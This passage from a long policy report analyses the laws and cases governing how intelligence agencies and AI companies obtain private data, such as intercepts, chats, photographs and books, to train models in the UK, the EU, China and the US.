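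The two parties can also change or waive the terms at any time if they both agree. OpenAI's wording became stricter within days, and it could become looser just as quickly without outsiders knowing. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations and, by Michael's account, was prepared to consider exceptions to the rest. A limit in one supplier's contract doesn't bind the next supplier, and an agency that downloads a model with freely available weights may have no supplier to answer to.

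Some critics of the Pentagon also dislike leaving this to companies. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that private corporations are making decisions about warfare "that are ultimately state obligations". Hegseth made a similar point when he objected to a company's veto, though he wanted fewer limits and she wants stronger ones. Both are right that an AI company has no democratic mandate to decide how much the government may know about its citizens.

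Contracts can set limits faster than statutes. OpenAI's ban on using bought data, if the parties signed it, took less than a week to agree, while Congress has debated the matter for years. A supplier can also build limits into its software, which may stop a search before it happens. But a contract is a useful addition to a statute, not a good substitute for one, because the people it is supposed to protect can't read it, enforce it or stop the parties from dropping it.

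### Bills to require a warrant

The House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024, by 219 votes to 199. It would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. The Biden administration opposed the bill, arguing that it would deny American agencies information that foreign governments and private companies could still buy. That is true, but it is also a reason to restrict the sale of such data to anyone.

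Two later bills, the Government Surveillance Reform Act and the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act, would close the broker loophole and restrict searches for Americans in Section 702 data. Scott reports that EPIC has endorsed both. The bills' supporters hoped to attach the changes to a renewal of Section 702, which Congress had not agreed on by mid-November. Any bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

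## Do British, European and Chinese laws reach secret programmes?

Britain has a statute for the large collections of personal data that its intelligence agencies buy, copy or receive; the United States has no equivalent. Since 2024, the British rules have been looser for some of the data that agencies use to train AI. The European Union's AI Act exempts national security, and China's rules on generative AI apply only to services for the public. In both places, secret state programmes are subject only to older, more general law.

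### Bulk personal datasets

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a bulk personal dataset is a set of information, such as the electoral roll, about many people, most of whom are not, and are unlikely to become, of interest to the intelligence agencies. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, need authorisation to keep such a dataset in electronic form for analysis, whether they bought it, asked another body for it or got it from an informant. According to the UK Government's code of practice for the agencies, *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), intercepted material normally stays under the separate rules for interception warrants.

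The usual authorisation is a warrant with a "double lock". A minister decides to issue the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve that decision, including the judgement that keeping the data is necessary and proportionate.

In August 2023 the Guardian reported that UK spy agencies were lobbying against what they called a "burdensome" limit on training AI models, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, *UK spy agencies propose weakening safeguards that limit AI training* (2023). In June, Lord Anderson, whom the Home Secretary had appointed to review the Investigatory Powers Act, had recommended lighter rules for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Parliament adopted them in the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, and they took effect that October.

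### Data with a "low or no" expectation of privacy

The lighter rules apply if the nature of a dataset is such that the people in it could have no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy. The official who decides this must consider all the circumstances, and five factors in particular:

- the nature of the data;
- how far the people concerned made it public or agreed to its publication;
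- whether an editor, or someone working to professional standards, controlled the publication;
- how widely known the data is;
- how much others have already used it in public.

The last factor matters for AI because, under the code, an agency can rely on it when industry or researchers have widely used a dataset, for example in data science. Many popular training sets consist of text or photographs scraped without permission. Each company that copies such a set strengthens an agency's case for using it, even though the people in it have not consented. The code also treats it as relevant that in some countries personal data is available on public forums, free or for a price. That wording could extend to leaked data.

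The code also lets an agency consider how it will use the data, which isn't among the five statutory factors. For example, data that wouldn't routinely qualify as "low or no" may do so if it is used only to build and test machine learning models. The Act's reference to all the circumstances gives the code some support. But the statutory test concerns the nature of the dataset, which doesn't change when a private photograph is used to train a model instead of being viewed by an analyst. This part of the code therefore seems open to challenge. In its *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice*, Privacy International complained that the drafts failed to limit the regime's ambiguity and its potential for arbitrary decisions.

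Approval is also easier, because the head of the agency, or an official acting for the head, can grant the authorisation without a minister. A Judicial Commissioner normally has to approve it, but reviews only whether the "low or no" test applies, with regard to the Act's general privacy duties. The agency decides whether keeping the data is necessary and proportionate.

Often no commissioner needs to approve the individual dataset. An agency can ask a commissioner to approve a whole category, such as datasets for "research and capability development", and for the next twelve months its own officials can authorise any dataset that fits. In urgent cases, officials can also act without prior approval, but a commissioner must review the decision within three working days.

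### From holiday photographs to a model

Suppose GCHQ wants a model that recognises weapons in images. It downloads ten million photographs that a foreign university collected from public social media pages, including a Leeds bus driver's holiday pictures. Because the dataset comes from abroad, GCHQ has up to six months to examine it and decide whether to keep it. During that time it can prepare the files but can't use them in investigations.

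An official concludes that the set of photographs qualifies, because researchers have used it for years and GCHQ will use it only to build and test models. If a commissioner has already approved a category for that purpose, no judge has to consider the photographs. The official is a colleague of the applicant but should be outside the applicant's line of management.

GCHQ needs a separate authorisation if an analyst later wants to search the dataset's photographs for a particular man. The code has no matching restriction on the finished model, which GCHQ built to scan images in real operations.

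When GCHQ no longer needs the photographs, it must schedule "all copies, extracts and summaries" for destruction, which means making access to the data impossible. The code doesn't mention models trained on the data. GCHQ could argue, probably correctly, that a model for recognising rifles is neither a copy nor a summary of the photographs. The argument is much weaker for a language model that has memorised passages from its training data. The American guidance of 2024 has the same gap.

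Intercepted calls would normally remain under the interception rules, which Parliament wrote with analysts' searches in mind. A minister can move an intercepted dataset into the bulk dataset regime if a commissioner agrees. Private calls should fail the test of "low or no" expectation of privacy, so an agency copying Unit 8200's project would probably not qualify for the lighter rules.

### The commissioner and the tribunal

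The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, oversees these powers with a staff of inspectors and technical experts. They have a right to enter any site and examine any document or computer system, and can start an inspection on their own initiative, but they must not jeopardise an operation. The agencies must record how many datasets they authorised without a judge's prior approval, so the commissioner can see how often they rely on the categories.

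The public learns less and learns it later. The commissioner reports every year, but the Prime Minister can remove passages before publication. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) came out in December 2025 and covers a year in which the lighter rules were in force for only eleven weeks. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee gets its own report on the approved categories, but the first could cover up to two years.

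The commissioner must tell people about serious errors that affected them when doing so is in the public interest. An error is serious only if it caused significant prejudice or harm, and a breach of human rights isn't enough by itself. The bus driver in Leeds would almost certainly not be told.

The driver could still complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears human rights claims against the agencies and can demand any information it needs from them. A complainant who loses usually learns only that the tribunal made no determination in their favour, which doesn't reveal whether an agency held their data.

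The tribunal can act forcefully when it has a case. On 19 November 2026 it ordered the government to acknowledge whether it had given Apple a secret order, reportedly to weaken the company's encrypted services, according to Privacy International's *Win! Tribunal orders UK Government to come clean about secret order*. But the press had already reported on the order to Apple, whereas a training set that nobody outside GCHQ has heard of is unlikely to lead to a complaint.

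### Privacy International's findings and the government's case

In its November 2026 study, Privacy International also examined which laws apply to the British agencies' use of AI. To fill gaps in the public record, the group drew on what other countries do and what the tools can do, and concluded that the agencies are "likely" to use AI for tasks including summaries, translation, sentiment analysis and profiling. Part of that list has direct support. As Privacy International notes, the then heads of MI6 and the CIA described in 2024 how their agencies used AI to summarise material and find key information. The evidence for profiling is more indirect.

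Privacy International found that agencies can escape safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves "serious gaps". It wants stronger safeguards and a ban on some uses of AI, especially for automated decisions.

The code supports the point about data protection, because the agencies must follow the Data Protection Act 2018 except where they need an exemption to safeguard national security. The point about human rights is less straightforward, because the Human Rights Act binds the agencies and they must be able to justify any interference with privacy as necessary and proportionate. Privacy International's broader conclusion, that the agencies use AI with few guardrails, is hard to reconcile with a commissioner's power to inspect all their computer systems. A stronger criticism is that Parliament designed those guardrails for datasets,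 and it is unclear how many still apply once an agency has trained a model on a dataset.

The government defended the lighter rules two years earlier, in the *Policy background* (2024) to the amending Act. It argued that useful intelligence was increasingly scattered across growing amounts of data and that the old rules restricted access even to telephone directories. Training a model requires a large and representative set of examples, partly to reduce bias. The government added that agencies training a model want it to learn patterns, such as the features that different weapons share, and don't look for information about individuals.

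That is a good argument for the weapon detector, and requiring a minister to sign a warrant for an online encyclopaedia would be wasteful. The argument is weaker for language models, which can memorise their training data. It also covers only training, while the people most affected by a model may be those whose messages it later sorts. Their privacy doesn't depend on whether anyone looked at the training data.

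### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. In line with them, the AI Act of 2024 doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies.

The word "exclusively" limits the military exclusion. If a police force borrows an army's face recognition system to look for burglars, the Act applies to that use. The exclusion also covers AI systems, which are finished applications, but not the foundation models inside them. A company that sells a language model across Europe therefore keeps its duties for that model even if a defence ministry also buys it.

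The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but this exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A company can therefore train a powerful model in private without the Act applying to that work. The exclusion may end before any public release, because a company also puts a system into service when it supplies it for its own use. The position is less clear for a foundation model that a company uses only internally, but the Act's preamble suggests that such a model stays outside the Act if its use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights.

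The EU's AI Act covers police systems, but its main duties for them have been delayed. Its rules for high-risk AI, which include requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), which lists law enforcement among the areas affected. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. When police forces have to register their high-risk systems, they will use a section of the EU database that the public can't see.

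### How far data protection law fills the gap

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no exemption for unreleased models. A company that secretly trains a model on Europeans' messages needs a legal basis from the start, and a regulator can inspect its work even if it releases nothing. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the amendments to the AI Act took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

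The GDPR doesn't cover a government's own national security work, and a separate directive covers police forces. Whether EU law protects someone from an intelligence agency therefore depends on how the agency gets the data. In October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on challenges by Privacy International, the French group La Quadrature du Net and others. It held that EU law applies when a government orders a telecoms company to store customers' data or pass it to an agency. A government can't order a company to hand over everyone's data, but it can order companies to store everyone's data for a limited time during a serious threat to national security, if a court or independent body can review the order.

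This protection doesn't apply when an agency taps a cable with its own equipment, because no company has to process the data for it. Only national law and the European Convention on Human Rights then apply, although the same conversation could end up in the same training set whether or not a company is involved.

### Does *Big Brother Watch* cover training?

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including Britain and every EU member. Under Article 8, a government can interfere with private life for national security, but it must show that the interference was lawful, necessary and proportionate.

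The leading judgment on mass interception is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). Campaign groups and journalists brought the case after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about British and American surveillance in 2013. The Court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but found unanimously that Britain's former regime violated Article 8. No independent body had authorised the interception, and warrant applications had not listed the categories of search terms analysts would use. Agencies had also used terms linked to particular people without prior internal approval. The Court's *UK surveillance regime* (2021) records that the judges found, by 12 votes to 5, no violation in the rules for requesting intercepted material from foreign agencies.

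The Court required "end-to-end safeguards", which means assessing necessity and proportionality at every stage, getting independent authorisation at the start, and having independent supervision and review. In judging a regime, it looks at whether national law defines:

- the grounds for authorising bulk interception;
- the circumstances in which an agency may intercept someone's communications;
- the procedure for authorisation;
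- the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material;
- the precautions for sharing it;
- limits on interception and storage, and when the agency must delete the material;
- how an independent body supervises compliance;
- how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards.

Neerhut and Hutson point out in *European Court of Human Rights holds that mass surveillance is not fundamentally* that the final two safeguards were new. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) argues that all the safeguards are effectively no more than best practice, because the Court makes an overall assessment. On that view, a country with a weak rule on deletion might still pass if it had a strong supervisor.

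The Court's analysis can be applied to training AI, although the case did not concern it. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* (2021) summarises the stages as interception and initial storage, filtering, examination, and continued storage and use. Article 8 applies at every stage, and the interference increases with each one. Training a model on intercepted calls is plainly a use of them. If so, national law should set out when an agency may train on intercepts and what happens to the model when the intercepts are due for deletion.

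The judgment probably covers training, but the Court makes an overall assessment, so it is hard to predict how strict it would be. A government could argue that training belongs at the mild end of the Court's scale because nobody listens to the calls. The British government argued something similar about bulk datasets. But the Court's scale is based on agencies filtering out most messages before anyone uses the rest. Training can use every message, including those no filter would have picked, and a model that has memorised a conversation can repeat it to any user.

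The Convention protects foreigners more than American surveillance law does. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the Court held that people living abroad can rely on Article 8 when British agencies intercept and search their communications in Britain. But the Court is slow. Its *Big Brother Watch* judgment came eight years after Snowden's leaks, when Parliament had already replaced the law in question.

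### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the human rights convention, opened a separate treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States were among the first to sign. The treaty does not cover national defence. Countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

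For a secret state programme, the treaty therefore mostly refers back to existing obligations. It does not give individuals an international court, so a European would still have to rely on the older convention.

### China's duty to assist and its exceptions for the state

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. An agency can ask a company for help, and the authorities can detain for up to 15 days anyone who obstructs the work. A request to an AI developer could cover its users' conversations, its engineers' time or a copy of a model, and the developer couldn't tell its users about the request.

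The law would make it very difficult for a company to refuse a lawful request, but it isn't evidence that an agency has made one to any particular developer. Western politicians often cite it as proof that Chinese companies spy for the state, which overstates what it shows. The Chinese government says it doesn't ask companies to hand over data stored abroad in breach of local law, but outsiders can't check that either.

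China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies to state bodies as well as companies. On paper, this is broader than the GDPR. State bodies must stay within their legal powers and process no more data than their duties require. But they don't need consent for processing that is necessary for those duties, and needn't notify anyone if the law requires secrecy or notice would impede their work. An intelligence agency can easily fit within these exceptions. If a state body breaks the law, a higher body or the data regulator orders it to correct the problem and may discipline the officials.

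China's main rules on generative AI date from August 2023. Providers must get their training data from lawful sources and have consent, or another legal basis, for any personal information in it. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, and they expressly exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public.

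A draft from April 2023 had also covered research and development. The final version lets engineers experiment without following the public-service rules, which suits a government that wants its companies to catch up with American ones. It also fits the role of the lead regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which controls what people can see online. A chatbot with millions of users matters more to that role than a model used only inside a company or a security ministry. The privacy law still applies to a company's unreleased model if its training data includes personal information.

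### Exemptions, supervisors and remedies

| Who runs the programme | What is exempt | Who supervises | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| British intelligence agency | Parts of data protection law, where national security requires it; "low or no" datasets need no minister's warrant | Investigatory Powers Commissioner; Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee | Complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, appeal in some cases, then go to the European Court of Human Rights |
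| Intelligence agency of an EU country | National security work, from both the AI Act and the GDPR | National bodies, which vary by country | Use national complaint bodies or courts, then the European Court of Human Rights |
| Company in the EU with an unreleased model | Research and development before release, from the AI Act but not the GDPR | Data protection authorities | Complain to the authority or sue the company |
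| Chinese intelligence agency | AI that it doesn't offer to the public, from the generative AI rules; wide exceptions to consent and notice in privacy law | Higher state bodies | Report abuse to a higher body; courts don't hear challenges to acts of state in defence or foreign affairs |
| Chinese company with an unreleased model | The model, from the generative AI rules but not privacy law | Cyberspace Administration of China and other regulators | Complain to a regulator or sue the company |

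## How do companies obtain private data for training, and what has stopped them?

Companies that train AI models already receive messages, photographs and voice recordings from customers who use their products, so they rarely need to intercept anything. They can get more data by copying other people's websites, asking a friendly firm for its files or buying a failing firm. Most of the cases below came to light through users, journalists or lawsuits, sometimes years after the companies obtained the data. The outcomes depended heavily on which law the people affected could use.

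### A switch set to "on"

In July 2024 users of X, Elon Musk's social network, noticed a setting that let their posts be used to train the Grok chatbot. X had switched it on for everyone without announcing it. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises X in the EU, took the company to the High Court in Dublin. Within days X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected from Europeans since May, and in September it made that commitment permanent.

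Under the GDPR, a company that trains on personal data usually relies on consent or on its "legitimate interest". Consent has to be a free, specific, informed and unambiguous choice, so silence or a pre-ticked box isn't enough. A company relying on legitimate interest doesn't need people's consent, but it must show that its interest is lawful and real, that it couldn't reasonably manage with less personal data, and that people's rights don't outweigh the interest, given what they would expect.

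Meta relied on legitimate interest when it announced that it would train on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. A German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop it. The court refused in May 2025, partly because Meta had told users in advance, let them object and left out private messages. Because the case was urgent, the court took only a preliminary view. Still, a company that follows Meta's example has a fair chance of training on Europeans' public posts without asking them. Training on private messages would be much harder to justify, because few people expect a company to use them that way.

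The United States has no general privacy statute of this kind. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, warned in February 2024 that a company that quietly rewrites its terms to allow AI training could be acting unfairly or deceptively. A change made openly is harder to challenge. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products whether it could train on their chats, in a pop-up with permission switched on by default. Europeans could object that a default setting isn't consent, but an American regulator would struggle to call the change secret.

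American courts look at whether users could have seen the terms. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* describes a 2026 ruling in a proposed class action over Grok. The judge found that the sign-up and chat screens didn't give reasonably conspicuous notice of xAI's terms. The ruling was only about where the case should be heard, but if users weren't properly shown the terms, a company may also have trouble proving that they agreed to training.

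### Voices at home and in meetings

Voice assistants sometimes start recording when nobody has spoken the trigger phrase. In 2019 the press reported that contractors were listening to such recordings from Apple's Siri. Users sued, and Apple later agreed to pay $95 million without admitting wrongdoing. In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings for too long, partly to improve its software, and an FTC commissioner commented that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law." Amazon paid $25 million and, CyberScoop reported, had to delete children's data and other voice recordings.

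People can also sue under wiretap laws written long before these products existed. They must show that a third party intercepted the contents of a conversation in transit without the required consent. Federal law normally requires only one participant's consent. California requires everyone's and allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so many of the lawsuits are filed there.

The hardest part is often deciding who counts as a party to a conversation. If a software company transcribes a customer's call to a shop, it could be an eavesdropper or merely the supplier of the shop's recording tool. Callers to firms including Verizon and Hulu sued Google over its call-centre software, and Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead in February 2025. At that stage, she required only that Google be able to use the calls for its own purposes, such as training models. Some other judges require an allegation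 that the supplier actually did so. Lin's test is far more useful against secret training because outsiders can often learn from published terms what a company is able to do with recordings, but can rarely see what it does with them.

Meeting tools raise the same problem. In August 2025 a man sued Otter.ai, a transcription company, after its notetaker recorded a video call he was on, though he had no Otter account. He alleges that Otter trains its models on such recordings without the consent of everyone present. Wiretap claims can succeed at trial. In the same month a San Francisco jury found that Meta had broken California's wiretap law by collecting information that women entered in Flo, a period-tracking app, although that case was about advertising data. Companies would like to narrow the Californian statute, and Law360's *Data Privacy & AI Issues To Watch For The Rest Of 2026* (2026)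 reported that the state legislature was considering a measure to reduce the flood of claims.

If the recorded meeting was about an unreleased product, the employer may also have a trade-secret claim. It must prove that the information was a trade secret and that someone obtained, disclosed or used it improperly. Employees can ruin such a claim. In 2023 Samsung staff pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and the company responded by restricting such tools. A firm whose own staff hand over its code under terms that allow training will struggle to prove that the developer took it improperly. Its case is much stronger if the developer trained on its files after promising in a contract not to.

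### Faces from the open web and from a dating site

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied photographs from social networks and other websites without asking the people pictured. It turned each face into a set of numbers and sold police forces a tool that can identify a stranger from a picture. The New York Times revealed the business in January 2020, when the collection held more than three billion images.

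Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The company has no office in the EU and disputes that European law applies to it, so the fines have done little to restrain it. Britain's regulator fined it £7.5 million, but a tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because Clearview served only foreign police and security bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed that decision and held that British data protection law covers the company's work. The ruling makes it harder for a private contractor to avoid the law by arguing that its customers are governments.

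An Illinois statute has had more practical effect. It requires a company to get written consent before it collects a faceprint, and lets people sue without showing that they suffered further harm. A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union barred Clearview from selling its database to most private businesses nationwide. In March 2025 a judge approved a second settlement. Clearview couldn't afford to pay the people in the photographs in cash, so the settlement gave them a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth about $52 million, which means they benefit if the company does well.

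The dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million of its users' photographs, along with location and other details, to Clarifai, which makes face recognition software, without any contract limiting their use. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* cites court documents in which Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, wrote in 2014 that OkCupid must have "a HUGE amount of awesome data".

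The FTC pursued OkCupid's transfer of personal data to Clarifai as deception, which means a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. The legal case was easy because OkCupid's privacy policy listed the kinds of organisation that might receive personal data, and Clarifai fit none of those categories. Uncovering the facts was harder, and the agency had to go to court to get the documents it wanted. The FTC alleged that OkCupid and its affiliate Match had hidden the transfer since September 2014, denied involvement when a news story exposed it, and tried to obstruct the investigation.

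In March 2026, twelve years after the transfer, OkCupid and Match agreed to a settlement that bans them from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. In effect, they promised to obey the law in future. The settlement contains no fine, because the FTC can't impose one for a first violation of this kind. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that it also lacks the compliance programme and the duty to notify people that many earlier privacy orders included.

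### Books, and what the lawsuits uncovered

Authors' lawsuits have revealed more about training data than privacy regulators have. In an American civil case, each side can demand the other's relevant internal documents, a process called discovery. The books that developers copied weren't private, but the copying was secret, and the documents show how developers behave when they think no outsider is watching.

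In a suit against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He ruled that scanning printed books the company had bought was also fair use, but that building a library from more than seven million pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that summer to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files, but it could keep its models.

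More details became public in January 2026, when a judge unsealed many of the documents. beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up’s plan to scan and dispose of millions*, which summarises the Washington Post's account of more than 4,000 pages, reports that Anthropic had spent tens of millions of dollars buying books, slicing off their spines and scanning them. The company called this Project Panama. Price (2026), in the *Washington Post*, quotes an internal planning document: "We don’t want it to be known that we are working on this." The secrecy is striking because the court had found this part of Anthropic's book collecting lawful. If the judge had kept the papers sealed after the settlement, the public might never have read them.

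Unsealed messages from a similar case show Meta engineers discussing downloads from pirate libraries. One wrote that doing this from a company laptop "doesn't feel right". According to an internal memo, the team got approval to use one such library after taking the question to "MZ", presumably Mark Zuckerberg. Judge Vince Chhabria nevertheless ruled in June 2025 that Meta's training on the books was fair use, mainly because the thirteen authors who sued had produced too little evidence of harm to their sales. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors have since asked for permission to appeal, pointing out that judges have already disagreed on the question.

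Differences in the law explain why the authors got $1.5 billion and OkCupid's users got nothing. American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully copied work, without proof of loss, so lawyers will finance a large case. People whose messages or photographs end up in a training set can claim similar damages only under a few statutes, such as those of California and Illinois.

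### Chats in a bankruptcy sale

Character.AI users talk to invented characters, some of which pose as therapists or doctors. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026 and offered its assets for auction. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises a statement by California's attorney general that the sale would include chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It would also include the risk scores the company gave to users it flagged.

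Character.AI users had good reason to think that nobody would sell their chats. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, describes a Justice Department filing that quotes the chatbot promising "a safe, confidential space" and assuring users that it wouldn't share anything without their permission. The department called the actual privacy policy "ambiguous". The attorneys general pointed to a passage telling users that the company didn't sell personal information. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company argued that the policy already permitted the transfer. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) notes that the department also wanted the company to produce earlier versions of the policy and explain how it had told users about changes.

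Under bankruptcy law, a company that has promised not to pass on personal data can sell it only in a way that is consistent with the promise, or after an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed and the court has found no breach of other laws. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Keeping Kids Safe* that the judge didn't require an ombudsman at the end of October, but had ordered the appointment of one by 18 November. The ombudsman advises the court and has no veto.

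The likely buyer was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported that its founders had set it up only a day before Character.AI picked it as opening bidder. The signed contract, which Rijo (2026) examined in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, required a court order moving the chats "without requiring any further consent". Character.AI's assurances about privacy and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules afterwards.

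Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million despite objections from 42 attorneys general, but *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) stated that the buyer would not receive any accounts or data of under-18s. The company insisted that the sale was of a working platform, not data, and that adults' chats would move so that adults could keep using their accounts. The sale still needed court approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

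Excluding minors' data from Character.AI's bankruptcy sale is a real concession, but it can't protect a child who registered as an adult. The larger gap is that the sale includes the AI models. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) cites the company's disclosure that it trains its models on users' interactions. The buyer could therefore receive models trained on children's conversations without receiving the conversations.

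### ToTok and the Emirati state

In 2019 millions of people downloaded ToTok, a free messaging and video-calling app. It was especially attractive in the United Arab Emirates, which restricted calls on WhatsApp and Skype. That December, The New York Times' *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It’s Secretly a Spy Tool* reported that the Emirati government used ToTok to spy. The newspaper relied on its own investigation and on American officials who knew of a classified intelligence assessment. The officials believed the app let the government follow "every conversation, movement, relationship, appointment, sound and image" of its users, as quoted by DW.

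Like other chat apps, ToTok asked users for access to their contacts, location, microphone and camera, and they agreed, so it didn't need to hack their phones. The New Arab's *UAE denies spying on users via popular Totok messaging app* quotes the security researcher Patrick Wardle, who thought the operators could find out who was talking to whom and then choose people for more advanced surveillance. His analysis supports the claim that the app could collect this information, but can't show who received it.

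The Emirati telecoms regulator denied the report, saying the country's laws "prohibit any kind of data breach and unlawful interception" (Arab News, *UAE denies developing popular Mideast app as spy tool*, 2019). A co-founder of ToTok also denied spying. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores, and Google briefly restored it before removing it again in February 2020. The intelligence link remains a reported claim, though a fairly strong one.

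The evidence that the messages were used for AI is much weaker. The Times connected ToTok with Pax AI, a data-mining firm in the same Abu Dhabi building as the Emirates' signals intelligence agency, and thought that its official developer, Breej Holding, was probably a front for the cyber-intelligence company DarkMatter. Global Voices' *ToTok, Baz and others* (2025) instead names the Emirati AI company G42 as the developer. These connections suggest that the people behind ToTok had the skill and motive to analyse the messages by machine, but no published document or witness account shows that anyone trained a model on them.

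### What developers must publish about training data

Two laws now require developers to disclose some information about their training data, even if nobody sues them. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of the training data for each general-purpose model on the European market. Under the European Commission's template of July 2025, a developer must name large public datasets, give the dates of its web scraping, and list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content scraped. It must also disclose whether it trained on users' conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and name those services.

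Developers don't have to list individual works, web pages or people in the template. A general description is enough for a private dataset that isn't publicly known. A small support forum where people discuss an illness would probably fall outside the top tenth of domains, although its contents may be far more sensitive than those of a large news site. The Act lets developers protect trade secrets, and the summary is meant to be broad rather than technically detailed.

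Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to describe the sources or owners of their datasets, the approximate amount and type of data, and when they collected it. They must also disclose whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted works, and whether they bought or licensed it. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. She may learn the name of a dataset and the period of collection, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

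The law exempts systems that a developer builds for national security, military or defence purposes and supplies only to a federal body. A classified version of a commercial model would qualify. The law also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, because the company doesn't offer them to the public.

xAI objected even to this law and sued at the end of 2025. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and forces it to speak against its will. A district judge refused to block the law while the case continues. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California defended the law as serving "an important governmental interest" in openness. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November. The trade-secret argument has some force when a company uses an unusual source that rivals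 haven't thought of, but it is hard to see what a rival would gain from learning that a dataset contains personal information.

Even a vague summary can be a useful lead. Character.AI's disclosure establishes that users' chats went into the models, which outsiders would otherwise have had to prove, although it doesn't identify anyone.

### Deleting the model

Algorithmic disgorgement is an order to delete a model because its developer built it with unlawfully obtained data. Older remedies were weaker because they let a company delete the data and keep what it had made from them. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote an FTC commissioner who complained that the agency had previously let violators keep algorithms that got much of their value from "ill-gotten data".

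The FTC first used the remedy in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested information from Facebook users. In 2021 it used the remedy against Everalbum, a photo storage app that had used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The order, quoted in Mintz (2024), gave Everalbum ninety days to destroy any models developed "in whole or in part" with the data. In 2022 the FTC made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, delete models built on data from children under 13 who used its diet app Kurbo. Amazon's Ring had to delete algorithms derived from home-security videos that it had unlawfully reviewed.

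*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* notes that other regulators and litigants have taken up the remedy and that its scope has grown. For example, the FTC's December 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was mainly about harm to shoppers whom its face recognition wrongly flagged as thieves.

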